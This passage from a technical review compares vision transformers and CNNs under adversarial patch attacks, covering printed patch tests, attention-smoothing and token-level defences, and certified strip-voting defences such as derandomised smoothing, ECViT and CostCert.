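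A printed patch also has to work in every frame the camera takes, whereas most white-box studies make a new patch for each image. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated decals on the roofs of vehicles seen from the air to attack SegFormer-B0, a transformer that labels every pixel of an image. Decals tailored to each view succeeded on all 24 views from almost directly overhead. A single decal for all vehicles and views succeeded on 58.3% of those views when it could use any colours, and on 41.7% when it had to be printable.

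#### Printed tests with a transformer

*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* includes the earliest printed attack on a vision transformer among these studies. The test used patches laser-printed on A4 paper and photographed with a phone, indoors and outdoors, at various distances and angles. In the published photographs, the patch fools ViT-B/16 even when the sheet is bent or the camera is tilted. But the study gives no success rate for the printed patches and doesn't test a CNN, so it shows only that a printed patch can work on a transformer.

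Many tests of printed patches leave out transformers. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), printed traffic-sign patches made using one CNN fooled that network on 78.3% of photographs and three other CNNs on 43.3% to 51.7%. These figures show that printed patches can transfer between CNNs, but not whether they would transfer to a transformer.

The nearest thing to a matched printed test comes from Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AngleRoCL*. Their patches are pictures from a text-to-image model, made from prompts such as "a blue square stop sign", and the attack succeeds if a detector reports a stop sign. Two existing methods, NDDA and MAGIC, supplied the basic pictures. AngleRoCL adds a learned word to the prompt, trained on YOLOv5's scores so that the picture works from more angles. The researchers printed 25 pictures per method on office paper and photographed them beside a road, from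 one distance and 15 angles between −70 and 70 degrees. All five detectors presumably received the same photographs, so distance, angle and light would have been identical:

| Pictures | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv10 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDDA | 40.27% | 7.73% | 15.20% | 22.40% | 56.27% |
| NDDA with AngleRoCL | 69.87% | 16.00% | 60.80% | 42.20% | 69.87% |
| MAGIC | 39.73% | 4.27% | 17.33% | 9.60% | 42.67% |
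| MAGIC with AngleRoCL | 83.73% | 27.73% | 72.53% | 55.73% | 89.60% |

RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR, has the highest rate in every row, though Faster R-CNN ties it in one. The other four detectors are wholly or mainly convolutional. RT-DETR's result is more striking because the patches were not tuned on it.

Still, this is weak evidence that transformers are easier to fool with printed images. The detectors were trained differently, and the CNN detectors vary widely, with Faster R-CNN much closer to RT-DETR than to YOLOv3. The ranking may also depend on the scene. When Ji and colleagues digitally pasted NDDA pictures into six street scenes, RT-DETR had the highest rate in three and Faster R-CNN in the other three.

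The attack is also unusual. A picture of a blue, square stop sign does look something like a stop sign, so a detector that is good at recognising odd examples may score badly here, even without noise-like pixels capturing its attention. Ji and colleagues also printed a conventional optimised patch, but it did not fool any of the five detectors at any angle.

#### A matched test in simulation

Shrestha and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, but in simulation. They attacked two segmentation models that shared a decoder, one built on ConvNeXt-T and the other on Swin-T, with full access to each. They simulated printing while optimising each decal, and required it to work across all the training vehicles. They also subtracted the success rate of an ordinary decal of the same size. The subtraction matters because having any decal on the vehicle accounted for between half and nine tenths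 of the apparent success against their object detectors.

The search for an attack initially failed on Swin-T, where the loss rose during optimisation. This made Swin-T look immune, because the attack beat the ordinary decal by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 11.5 on ConvNeXt-T. The original loss used the model's probability $p$ that a pixel belonged to a vehicle, and its gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is tiny when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. The median log-odds for vehicle pixels outside the decal were 6.9 for ConvNeXt-T and 8.2 for Swin-T, which makes the factor almost four times smaller for Swin-T.

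The researchers then used the log-odds directly and changed how the program represented the decal's colours. The attack's advantage rose to 15.2 points on ConvNeXt-T and 5.6 on Swin-T. The decals transferred weakly in both directions, with a gain of 3.2 points from ConvNeXt-T to Swin-T and 6.0 the other way. Swin-T was still harder to attack, as it was with small patches in image classification, but each figure comes from one optimisation run. The test also didn't include a plain transformer with global attention, which is the type that fails most easily under aligned patches.

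The printed part of the study was inconclusive. Shrestha and colleagues put decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from scaled-down heights. None of the 21 usable attacks fooled RetinaNet, a CNN detector. With so few photographs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, so the result is consistent with the 12.1% predicted in simulation. They also tried to test segmentation, but the model located the undecorated vehicle well enough in only five of 24 photographs, too few to measure the effect of an attack.

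## Can changes to attention or tokens protect a transformer?

Changes to attention or tokens stop many existing patches, but there is little evidence that they would stop an attacker who designs the patch around them. Some defences make attention harder to capture, and others look for attacked tokens and disable them. None of the defences discussed here comes with a proof that a patch will fail, so the evidence for them depends heavily on the attacks used in testing. Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that stronger, adaptive attacks have already broken several patch defences. Accuracy against patches made without the defence in mind is therefore only an upper estimate of robustness.

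### Smoothing the attention weights

If a patch works by capturing attention, an obvious remedy is to make attention harder to concentrate. Gu and colleagues do this by dividing every attention score by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}/T}}.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for query $i$. The division shrinks the differences between scores, which brings the weights closer together. In the earlier example with 197 tokens, where all the other tokens score 0, the patch's token gets these weights:

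| Score of the patch's token | $T=1$ | $T=1.3$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 19% | 6% |
| 8 | 94% | 71% | 22% |
| 16 | 100% | 99.9% | 94% |

At a temperature of 2, a score of 8 gives the patch 22% of the attention instead of 94%. Gu and colleagues tested lower temperatures, from 1.0 to 1.3. Smoothing made DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small harder to fool and rarely reduced their accuracy on clean images. They report the gains only as curves and don't claim that smoothing makes DeiT as robust as a ResNet.

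Smoothing also helped LeViT, the hybrid model, but made almost no difference to Swin. Gu and colleagues attribute this to Swin's design. In one of Swin's 49-token windows, a temperature of 1.3 would cut the weight of a token with a score of 5 from 76% to 49%, if the other tokens scored 0. Smoothing should therefore have helped Swin more if patches caused most of its errors by capturing attention. But small patches fooled Swin only about as often as they fooled CNNs, so smoothing had less room to help.

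Gu and colleagues don't say whether they optimised new patches at each temperature. This matters because a finished patch rarely works on another model, so one made at a temperature of 1 might fail at 1.3 simply because the model is slightly different. If they did rerun the attack each time, the test is much better, because the gradient passes through the smoothed softmax and the attack adapts to it.

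#### Does smoothing always reduce the damage?

Gu and colleagues argue that smoothing keeps a token closer to its clean version. They measure how far an attack moves token $i$ with

$$d=\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j-\sum_j a^{*}_{ij}\,x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ are the token vectors from the previous layer and $a^{*}_{ij}$ are the attention weights for the clean image. They then state that $d$ is smaller with smoothed attention than with ordinary attention. They don't prove this, and it isn't true in general.

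Suppose that a token showing the object has a score of 8, a weak patch has a score of 2, and everything else scores 0. With ordinary attention, the object gets 94% of the weight and the patch gets 0.2%, so the patch barely changes the output. Smoothing the attention with a temperature of 2 cuts the object's weight to 22% and raises the patch's to 1.1%. This moves the output much further from its clean value than the patch did. Smoothing reduces the weight of whichever token has the highest score, so it helps only if that token belongs to the patch. Gu and colleagues assume that it does, since they describe the patch's weight as close to 1.

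The formula also holds fixed the token vectors and the attention scores, both of which an attacker can change. It uses the same token vectors in both sums, so it counts the shift in attention but not the patch's new content. It compares smoothed and ordinary attention at the same scores, but an attacker can raise the scores. To regain 94% of the weight, the attacker would need a score of $8T$, which is 10.4 at the highest temperature tested. Limits on pixel values limit the scores, but 10.4 may not be much harder to reach than 8. Capping each attention weight would set a firmer limit because no score could push a weight above the cap, although a patch that covers several tiles could still combine several capped weights.

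Smoothing may also fail if the model is trained with it from the start. Dividing the scores by $T$ has the same effect as dividing all the queries and keys by $\sqrt T$, so the model could learn larger query and key weights that cancel the temperature completely.

### Replacing the average

Smoothing changes how much weight each token gets, but the output is still a weighted average, which one extreme value can shift a lot. Mu and Wagner (2021), in *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention*, proposed replacing the average with an aggregation that is less sensitive to outliers.

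A weighted average is the solution to a least-squares problem. For attention weights $a_j$ and values $v_j$, the ordinary output is the vector $u$ that minimises

$$\sum_j a_j\lVert v_j-u\rVert^2 .$$

Squaring the distances gives far-away values a large influence on the result. A robust version replaces the square with a function that grows more slowly, such as the distance itself, which would give the weighted median if the values were single numbers. A standard way to compute such an estimate starts from the ordinary average, divides each token's weight by the distance of its value from that average, takes a new average, and repeats. Each step reduces the influence of values far from the rest.

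The later *ProTransformer* (2024) also starts from this least-squares view, but uses a faster version of the repeated averaging. Its layer plugs into an existing transformer and can work without further training. *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* instead treats attention as an estimate of where data points are dense, and gives outliers less weight. Both are general defences that were not designed specifically for patches.

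A simple example shows what this can and can't do against a patch. Let the patch's value be 100 and every other token's value be 0:

| Patch's attention weight | Weighted average | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 43 | 0 |
| 94% | 94 | 100 |

When the patch has 43% of the attention weight, it has no effect on the median. At 94%, it is no longer an outlier, and using the median makes the result slightly worse. A robust average that still relies on the attention weights therefore protects against an extreme value but not against fully captured attention. Smoothing helps with captured attention but not with extreme values, so the two might work better together. At a temperature of 2, the patch's weight would fall from 94% to 22%, and it would again have no effect on the median.

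Real tokens also vary more than the zeros in this example. If a photograph shows a small bird against the sky, the few tokens that show the bird may be the outliers. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for a value that causes an error but is still close to the others, so a convincing test would have to optimise the patch through the robust average.

### How STRAP-ViT picks out and changes tokens

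*STRAP-ViT* changes the tokens before the first attention layer and does not alter attention itself. Before that layer, each token depends only on its own image tile and position, so the patch hasn't yet affected the tokens around it.

The method first turns each token into a probability distribution by applying a softmax to its entries. It then measures how far this distribution $p$ is from a reference distribution $q$, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

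$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(p)-\tfrac12H(q).$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is higher when a distribution is more evenly spread. The divergence is 0 when $p$ and $q$ are the same and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they do not overlap. In the detailed description, $q$ is the average distribution at that position over a set of clean images, but the overview describes a comparison with the other tokens. The idea is that patches contain unusual, noise-like patterns, so their tokens should have unusually high scores.

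The defence then selects the $K$ highest-scoring tokens, with $K$ set to 2, 4 or 8 out of 196. It alters each one with a random selection of three operations, in random order. One limits the token's length, another shrinks and shifts it, and the third applies a softmax. In a token with 768 entries, the softmax makes the average entry about 0.001, so little of the original content probably survives. The result is probably close to deleting the token, which Jain and colleagues found that transformers tolerate well.

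The defence needs no training. These are the ImageNet accuracies with patches of 50 by 50 pixels, for ViT-B/16 and for DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels and then given a classifier:

| Attack | ViT-B/16, undefended | ViT-B/16, defended | DINOv2, undefended | DINOv2, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 80.5% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| Adversarial Patch | 1.2% | 78.3% | 5.0% | 83.8% |
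| LaVAN | 0.3% | 78.5% | 4.1% | 82.2% |
| GDPA | 12.9% | 76.1% | 18.7% | 80.6% |

The first two attacks are the methods of Brown and colleagues and of Karmon and colleagues, and GDPA uses a generator. Results were similar on Caltech-101, a smaller dataset. With five 25-by-25-pixel patches in each image, ViT-B/16's accuracy recovered from 3.1% to 73.4%.

If these numbers are right, the defence removes nearly all the damage. But the published results contain some clear mistakes. One accuracy is 100.3%, and the results for two, three and four patches per image exactly match the GDPA results for single patches of three different sizes. At least one of those two sets is probably a copying error.

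The reported token counts are puzzling too. *STRAP-ViT* chooses $K$ so that the altered tokens cover at least half of the patch, yet for two 40-by-40-pixel patches it uses four tokens, which can cover at most 32% of the patches' area. The paper says that some attacks fail with less coverage. Even so, it would be surprising if the remaining two thirds were harmless, since a single tile is enough for a tailored attack.

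#### What happened when the attacker knew?

*STRAP-ViT* includes an adaptive attack. The attacker keeps the patch's divergence below the highest value of any token in the clean image, and optimises the patch to still work after all three operations. This lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline. If that means percentage points, ViT-B/16 would keep about 65% accuracy, which would still be an excellent result. However, taking the defence into account let the attacker do several times as much damage as the ordinary patches, which lowered accuracy by only two to four points.

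The paper describes this test in two paragraphs, without giving the patch size, the number of optimisation steps or a table of results, so it's difficult to judge how strong the attack was. A stronger attack probably exists, because the divergence is a single number per token, while the attacker controls 768 colour values in each fully covered tile. This gives the attacker many ways to keep that number normal and still do harm.

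An attacker could also use decoys because $K$ is limited. A 40 by 40 pixel patch always overlaps at least nine image tiles, so even with $K=8$ at least one of them stays unaltered. The attacker could make some tiles conspicuous and put the harmful pattern in the others. The reported attack tried to hide the whole patch, which is more than an attacker needs to do.

The randomness may not help much either. There are only 15 ways to choose and order the three operations for a token, although their settings can also vary. An attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as Brown and colleagues did over positions and rotations. The four attacks in the main tests do not include Patch-Fool or Attention-Fool, the two that target attention directly.

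*STRAP-ViT* also reports 78.8% accuracy under attack from a 40 by 40 pixel patch, and compares this with lower figures for other defences, including one of 41.7%. The 41.7% comes from *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022) and is a certified accuracy for patches covering 2% of the image, so it can't be compared with accuracy under one particular attack.

### Using attention as an alarm

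If an adversarial patch works by capturing the model's attention, unusually high attention may also reveal where the patch is. Liu and colleagues built a defence on this idea and report that it correctly detects more than 95% of adversarial patches. According to *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024), the defence looks for image tiles with suspiciously high attention in the middle layers, where these patches tend to be active, and then masks those tiles in the input.

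Masking suits transformers because they cope well with missing tiles, so masking a harmless tile by mistake does little damage. Such mistakes are likely, though, because attention sinks also form in photographs without an adversarial patch.

More seriously, the attacker may not need high attention, since attacks based only on cross-entropy already break many transformers. An attacker who knows about the alarm could penalise high attention in the layers it monitors, or draw attention to a harmless tile elsewhere. A 95% detection rate on patches designed to attract attention is little evidence that the alarm would catch patches designed to avoid it.

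Sun and colleagues use attention to detect patches. Their detector hides random parts of the image and fills them in with a masked autoencoder, a model that has learned to reconstruct missing tiles from the visible ones. It then runs the classifier on the original and reconstructed images, compares their attention maps and class tokens, and rejects the image if the difference exceeds a threshold. Reconstruction should change an ordinary tile very little, but a patch has no natural connection to its surroundings, so replacing it should change the attention maps and class tokens a lot.

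They tested the detector on three sets of small images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, against nine attacks that included Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separating attacked from clean images and 0.5 means guessing, the better of its two versions scored 1 or close to it. The thresholds allow false alarms on 1% or 5% of clean images.

In the main tests, the attackers didn't take the detector into account. Sun and colleagues also designed an attack to evade it, and they report that the detector still worked. That makes this one of the better-tested defences here, but detecting an attacked image is easier than classifying it correctly. A self-driving car that rejects its view of a stop sign avoids misreading the sign but still doesn't know it is there.

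### What would the same defence look like in a CNN?

A patch can also dominate the average in a CNN, which has no attention weights to smooth. In the earlier example, a patch raised one of ResNet-50's final features from 1 to 100 at one of 49 positions, which tripled that feature's average. Limiting values to 2 would reduce the average to about 1.02, and using the median instead would give exactly 1.

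This works only if the patch affects only a few of the 49 positions. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the receptive fields are so large that a patch can influence most positions. CNN versions of this defence therefore use networks with small receptive fields and then clip or mask suspicious features, as Sun and colleagues describe. Transformers have a similar problem after the first attention layer, because other tokens then contain some of the patch's content. *STRAP-ViT* avoids this by acting before that layer, but it can then assess each token using only that token's own tile.

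No study seems to test a token-level defence and its CNN counterpart under the same attack. Adversarial training is the main defence researchers have tried on both architectures. Defences that clean up the image before it reaches the model would also suit a comparison of the two, because they work with any classifier. One such defence, Jedi, finds regions with unusually high entropy and repaints them. *STRAP-ViT* reports 70.6% accuracy for a transformer defended by Jedi, but its comparison includes no CNN. Running Jedi on matched versions of DeiT-small and ResNet-50, with patches optimised against the defence and model together, would show whether one architecture is easier to defend.

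Without such a test, we can only compare the gains with the gap between undefended models. That gap was 31 points in Gu and colleagues' one-tile attack, and smoothing would have to halve DeiT-small's fooling rate to close it. *STRAP-ViT* reports gains of more than 70 points in several tests, over twice the gap, but most of the patches were made without taking the defence into account.

Croce and Hein's stronger attack, which searches hundreds of patch positions, left DeiT-small and ResNet-50 with almost no accuracy, so the choice between them hardly mattered. The best adversarially trained models kept about 22%. A token-level defence that kept even 30% under that search, with the attacker optimising against the defence, would matter far more than the choice between the two models.

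## Why do transformers work well in certified defences that classify image fragments?

These defences need a model that can recognise an object from a thin slice of an image, and how the model reacts to a patch doesn't matter. Transformers are usually good at recognising slices, and they can skip the blank parts of the image, which makes the defence much faster. Training also matters a great deal, and at least one CNN has beaten a plain transformer of about the same size at this task.

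### Limiting how much a patch can touch

The first certified defence against patches tracked the range of values that every number inside the network could take under any possible patch. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports that it certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, but with a clean accuracy of only 47.8%. Its designers thought it unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Simpler defences did scale. They split the evidence for a prediction into many pieces that each depend on a small part of the image, so a patch can affect only some of them.

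*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020; unrelated to the later brain-scan method of the same name) shows that an ordinary CNN doesn't have this property. Each of ResNet-50's final feature vectors has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the image. The researchers attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with patches covering 3% of the image, then classified each feature vector separately. The attack raised the share of vectors classified wrongly from 59.9% to 84.4%, but it made the prediction for the whole image wrong 99.9% of the time, partly by creating a few extremely large values that dominated the average.

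BagNet removes the first of these weaknesses. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced it as a modified ResNet-50 that classifies an image from small squares, ignoring their positions. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among the model's top five for 87.6% of images. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, it was about as accurate as AlexNet, a much older CNN.

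A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of a standard image. It overlaps a 17-pixel square only if the square starts in one of 32 + 17 − 1 = 48 positions in each direction, so it overlaps 2,304 of the 43,264 possible squares, or about 5%. These defences also have to stop extreme values from dominating the average. Clipped BagNet limits how large each value can be, while PatchGuard detects and masks suspiciously large values.

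Both defences were much less accurate on clean images than an ordinary ResNet-50, which scores 76.1% on ImageNet. In a comparison by Salman and colleagues, Clipped BagNet had 49.5% clean accuracy and certified 7.1% of images against 2% patches, while PatchGuard had 54.6% and certified 26.0%. PatchGuard's guarantee also depends on choosing the right mask size in advance, and the version built for 2% patches certifies nothing against 3% patches.

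### Strips and votes

Derandomised smoothing, Levine and Feizi's method, works with any kind of classifier. It keeps one vertical strip of the image, $b$ pixels wide, and blanks out the rest. A base classifier, trained on images blanked in the same way, then labels what remains. The method repeats this with the strip starting at every column, wrapping around at the edge, and predicts the class with the most votes.

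Earlier smoothing defences kept a random selection of pixels. They couldn't try every possible selection, so they estimated the vote from a sample, and their guarantees held only with high probability. An image 224 pixels wide has only 224 strips, so a defence that classifies strips can count every vote. On CIFAR-10, counting every vote instead of sampling raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

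Keeping neighbouring pixels together also makes a fragment less likely to include part of the patch. Levine and Feizi give the example of a 3 by 3 pixel patch on an 8 by 8 pixel image. Four pixels chosen at random include part of the patch 46% of the time, but a 2 by 2 block does so only 25% of the time.

The certificate follows from counting strips. Let the patch be $m$ pixels wide, with its left edge at column $i$. A strip touches the patch only if the strip's own left edge lies between columns $i-b+1$ and $i+m-1$, so the patch touches exactly

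$$\Delta = m+b-1$$

strips. All the others contain the same pixels as before the attack, so their votes can't change. In the worst case, all $\Delta$ touched strips originally voted for the winning class and now vote for the runner-up. The winner loses $\Delta$ votes and the runner-up gains $\Delta$, which cuts the lead by $2\Delta$. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, the prediction is therefore safe whenever

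$$n_c > \max_{c'\neq c} n_{c'} + 2(m+b-1).$$

For a 224-pixel image with 19-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, $\Delta = 32+19-1 = 50$, so the winner needs a lead of more than 100 votes:

| Vote without a patch | Lead | Worst possible vote with a patch | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 to 59 | 106 | 115 to 109 | yes |
| 160 to 64 | 96 | 110 to 114 | no |

The winning class needs fewer votes when the other votes are spread over many classes. For example, a class with 120 votes is safe if no rival has more than 19. Levine and Feizi also let the base classifier abstain when no class scores highly enough, which stops uninformative strips from adding votes to a rival. This helped a lot with handwritten digits, where many strips are completely black, but had little effect on CIFAR-10 photographs.

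A failed test doesn't prove that an attack exists. The 160-to-64 image fails because the simple test assumes that all 50 touched strips had voted for the winner. A more exact test checks each patch location separately. If three of the 50 strips touched at one location had already voted for the runner-up, the winner keeps at least 113 votes and the runner-up can reach at most 111. If the winner stays ahead at every location, the prediction is safe.

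Wider strips are easier to recognise, but a patch touches more of them. With 37-pixel strips, the same patch touches 68, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 136 votes.

Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 by 5 pixel patches, nearly twice as many as the earlier defence, with 83.8% clean accuracy. Their results were much lower on ImageNet, where they certified 13.9% of images against 42 by 42 pixel patches, with 44.6% clean accuracy.

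### Changing only the base classifier

Salman and colleagues kept this certificate and replaced the CNN with a vision transformer. They fine-tuned three pairs of models on 19-pixel strips of ImageNet photographs. The table gives certified accuracy against patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image, and the time needed to classify 1,024 images:

| Base classifier | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% | Seconds |
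|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 50.6% | 24.1% | 19.8% | 16.9% | 39.8 |
| ViT-T | 5 million | 52.3% | 27.3% | 22.9% | 19.9% | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 million | 61.4% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |

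The transformer did better in every pair, with fewer parameters. Against 2% patches, it was ahead by about 3 points in the smallest pair, 13 in the middle pair and 10 in the largest. The advantage starts with single strips, which ViT-S labelled up to 12 points more accurately than ResNet-50. More accurate labels give the correct class a larger lead, so more images pass the test. The gaps were smaller on CIFAR-10, where ViT-S had a certified accuracy of 63.8% against patches of 4 by 4 pixels, compared with 59.0% for ResNet-50.

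The defence also reduced clean accuracy less for the transformers. ViT-S lost 16 points compared with its undefended version, while ResNet-50 lost 25. When Salman and colleagues widened ViT-B's strips to 37 pixels at test time, without retraining, clean accuracy rose to 73.2%, about three points below an undefended ResNet-50. Certified accuracy against 2% patches hardly changed, at 38.2%, so the more accurate strip labels made up for the larger vote lead that wider strips require.

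They expected transformers to suit this task because attention can focus on the visible strip from the first layer. The earlier occlusion results also favoured transformers, but they came mostly from models that had never trained on blanked images. Here both models had trained on such images, so the ResNets' trouble with unfamiliar black areas can't explain the whole gap.

### Skipping the blank tiles

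The speed advantage comes from leaving out tokens. Salman and colleagues drop every token whose image tile is completely blank. The remaining tokens keep their position vectors, which encode where the strip was in the image, and accuracy barely changes.

A 19-pixel strip usually overlaps two columns of 16-pixel tiles, or 28 of the 196 tiles, and occasionally three columns. A ViT that skips the blank tiles therefore usually processes only a seventh of the tokens. Comparing tokens with each other then takes about a 49th of the computation it did before, because that computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. Most of the computation is in the small networks that process each token separately, and this part falls to a seventh. A CNN can't skip the blank pixels in this way, so with this defence ViT-B was faster than ResNet-18, although it has about seven times as many parameters.

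The defence can save more time by using only every tenth strip. A 32-pixel patch then touches at most 5 of the 23 strips, and the winning class needs a lead of more than 10 votes. ViT-B took 3.2 seconds for 1,024 images, about five times as long as an undefended ResNet-50, and still had a certified accuracy of 36.9% against both 1% and 2% patches. The two results are the same because a 1% patch, which is 23 pixels wide, can also touch up to 5 of these strips and so requires the same lead.

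Salman and colleagues also tried square blocks instead of strips. A standard image has 50,176 possible blocks, so this is practical only with token dropping and with many blocks skipped. On ViT-B, the share of images certified was up to five percentage points lower with blocks than with strips.

### Training a transformer on fragments

*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen et al., 2022) changes both the transformer's training and its attention. The model, ECViT, learns to classify strips and reconstruct hidden parts of the image at the same time. It predicts the hidden parts as compact codes from another pretrained network, which is easier than predicting the missing pixels.

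Reconstructing a whole photograph from one thin strip would be too difficult, so the training has three stages. In the first, the model sees about 60% of the image and reconstructs all of it. In the second, it sees 30% and reconstructs 60%. In the last, it sees only a strip of the final width and reconstructs the 30% of the image around it.

ECViT also processes several strips at once by dividing the image into neighbouring strips and computing attention separately within each. With 37-pixel strips, one pass covers about seven, so the defence needs 37 passes instead of 224. The certificate depends on this separation, because attention between strips would let a patch change the votes of strips it doesn't touch.

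Chen and colleagues compared ECViT with ordinary models in the same vote, using 37-pixel strips and 2% patches:

| Base classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.60% | 21.86% | 69.0 |
| ViT-S | 69.01% | 28.07% | 87.1 |
| ECViT-S | 69.88% | 29.74% | 23.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 74.89% | 36.69% | 567.8 |
| ViT-B | 74.68% | 31.88% | 136.8 |
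| ECViT-B | 78.58% | 41.70% | 40.5 |

The new method raised ViT-B's certified accuracy by almost ten points but ViT-S's by less than two. Most of the larger model's gain came from the first reconstruction stage. A version with only that stage, trained for the same total time, reached a certified accuracy of 38.78%. Against much larger patches, covering a tenth of the image, ECViT-B still had a certified accuracy of about 17%.

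The timings confirm that transformers are not automatically faster here. The plain ViT-S processed all the blank tiles and was slower than ResNet-50.

### How much of the gain comes from the architecture?

A transformer isn't always the better base classifier. ResNeXt-101, a CNN about the size of ViT-B (89 million parameters against 86 million), certified almost five percentage points more of the images when both had ordinary training on strips. ViT-B beat a larger CNN by ten points in the study by Salman and colleagues, but that study used a different CNN, different starting weights and different training settings.

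Their comparison probably also overstates the architecture's effect. The transformers started from DeiT's published weights, and the CNNs from the standard ResNet weights. DeiT's training recipe includes CutMix, which trains a model to recognise objects from pieces of a photograph. The ResNets overfitted so badly on strips that the researchers had to stop training them early. ResNet-50 certified fewer images than the much smaller ResNet-18, which suggests the set-up didn't suit the larger network.

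An appendix experiment supports this suspicion. When Salman and colleagues used 37-pixel strips for training as well as testing, ResNet-50's certified accuracy against 2% patches rose from 18% to 27%. Changing the width improved ViT-S by only 1.3 points. This left the best ResNet-50 about six points behind the best ViT-S, less than half the original gap.

Six points is still a substantial difference between models of similar size, and Chen and colleagues found about the same gap between ViT-S and ResNet-50 with their own training. But no one seems to have compared a modern CNN with a transformer after starting both from equally good weights, tuning the strip width for each and giving both the reconstruction training. The best evidence for transformers is therefore that ECViT-B both certified more images than ResNeXt-101 and was 14 times faster.

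### Why can a model that is easy to fool support a strong certificate?

The proof assumes the attacker controls the vote of every strip the patch touches, so the guarantee is the same whether the base classifier resists the patch in those 50 strips or fails in all of them. The guarantee depends on the other 174 strips, which the attacker can't change. The base classifier therefore needs to be accurate on clean strips with most of the image missing.

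A patch can still capture all the attention within a strip, but the damage is limited to that strip because the model processes each strip separately or, in ECViT, computes attention separately within each one.

DeiT-small shows that resisting patches without a defence and classifying image fragments are largely separate abilities. When Croce and Hein searched hundreds of positions for a single 16 by 16 pixel patch, the model's accuracy fell to 0.0%. The ViT-S that Salman and colleagues used has the same architecture and started from DeiT weights. After fine-tuning on strips and with voting added, it correctly classified 31.6% of images under any possible patch of 32 by 32 pixels, four times the area.

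Huang, Ma and Li (2023) built *PatchCensor* on transformers, intending their tolerance of missing content to make up for their weakness against patches. The defence blocks attention to one region of the image at a time and compares the predictions. If they all agree, the answer is safe, because at least one of the blocked regions must have contained the whole patch. Otherwise the system warns the user.

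Huang and colleagues' PatchCensor certified 67.1% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image. It needed no extra training and kept the undefended transformer's 81.8% clean accuracy. PatchCensor guarantees only that an attack will be detected, while the voting defences guarantee the correct answer, so the 67.1% isn't comparable with the certified accuracies above.

A voting certificate covers only the type of attack it was calculated for. Two patches of 48 by 48 pixels could touch 132 strips of 19 pixels, so the winning class would need a lead of more than 264 votes, but there are only 224 votes in total. Faint changes to the whole image touch every strip, so the certificate gives no guarantee against them. Levine and Feizi found that their defended CIFAR-10 model was somewhat less accurate under such an attack than an undefended one.

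### Better counting since 2022

Certified accuracy for a single predicted class has hardly changed since ECViT. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the more recent of two other transformer-based voting defences reaches 41.2% against 32-pixel patches, with 71.4% clean accuracy. A defence that masks regions instead of voting now reaches 53.4%.

Voting has improved more for systems that show several answers, such as a shopping app that lists likely products. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* that earlier certificates for such lists gave the attacker far too many votes. In their example, nine of 17 strips vote for panda, four for dog and four for cat. The patch touches three of the panda strips, which leaves panda with six votes. The older method adds all three lost votes to both dog and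 cat, giving each seven, and concludes that panda could drop to third place.

But the attacker can give out only three votes. Dog and cat each need two more to tie with panda, four in total, so panda must stay in the top two. The new method, CostCert, compares the number of votes an attacker needs with the number a patch can affect, for every patch location.

With a ViT-B and 19-pixel strips, CostCert guaranteed that the correct class would stay in the top five for 66.4% of ImageNet images under patches covering 2% of the image. The older counting method guaranteed this for 52.1% using the same votes. For the top class alone, both methods gave 41.0%, because only one other class has to overtake the correct one and no vote gets counted twice.

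The difference between CostCert and the older methods grows with patch size. A 96-pixel patch touches 114 of the 224 strips, more than half, so no class is guaranteed first place. The older methods also failed completely for the top five and top ten, while CostCert still certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images, depending on the dataset and list length.

#### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

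Researchers usually calculate certified accuracy on clean test images, but a voting certificate is also useful in deployment, where an input may already contain an adversarial patch. If the input passes the certification test, no change within a single patch could alter the prediction. The original clean image differs from an attacked input only within the patch, so it must get the same prediction. That prediction could still be wrong, because the defence may misclassify the clean image.

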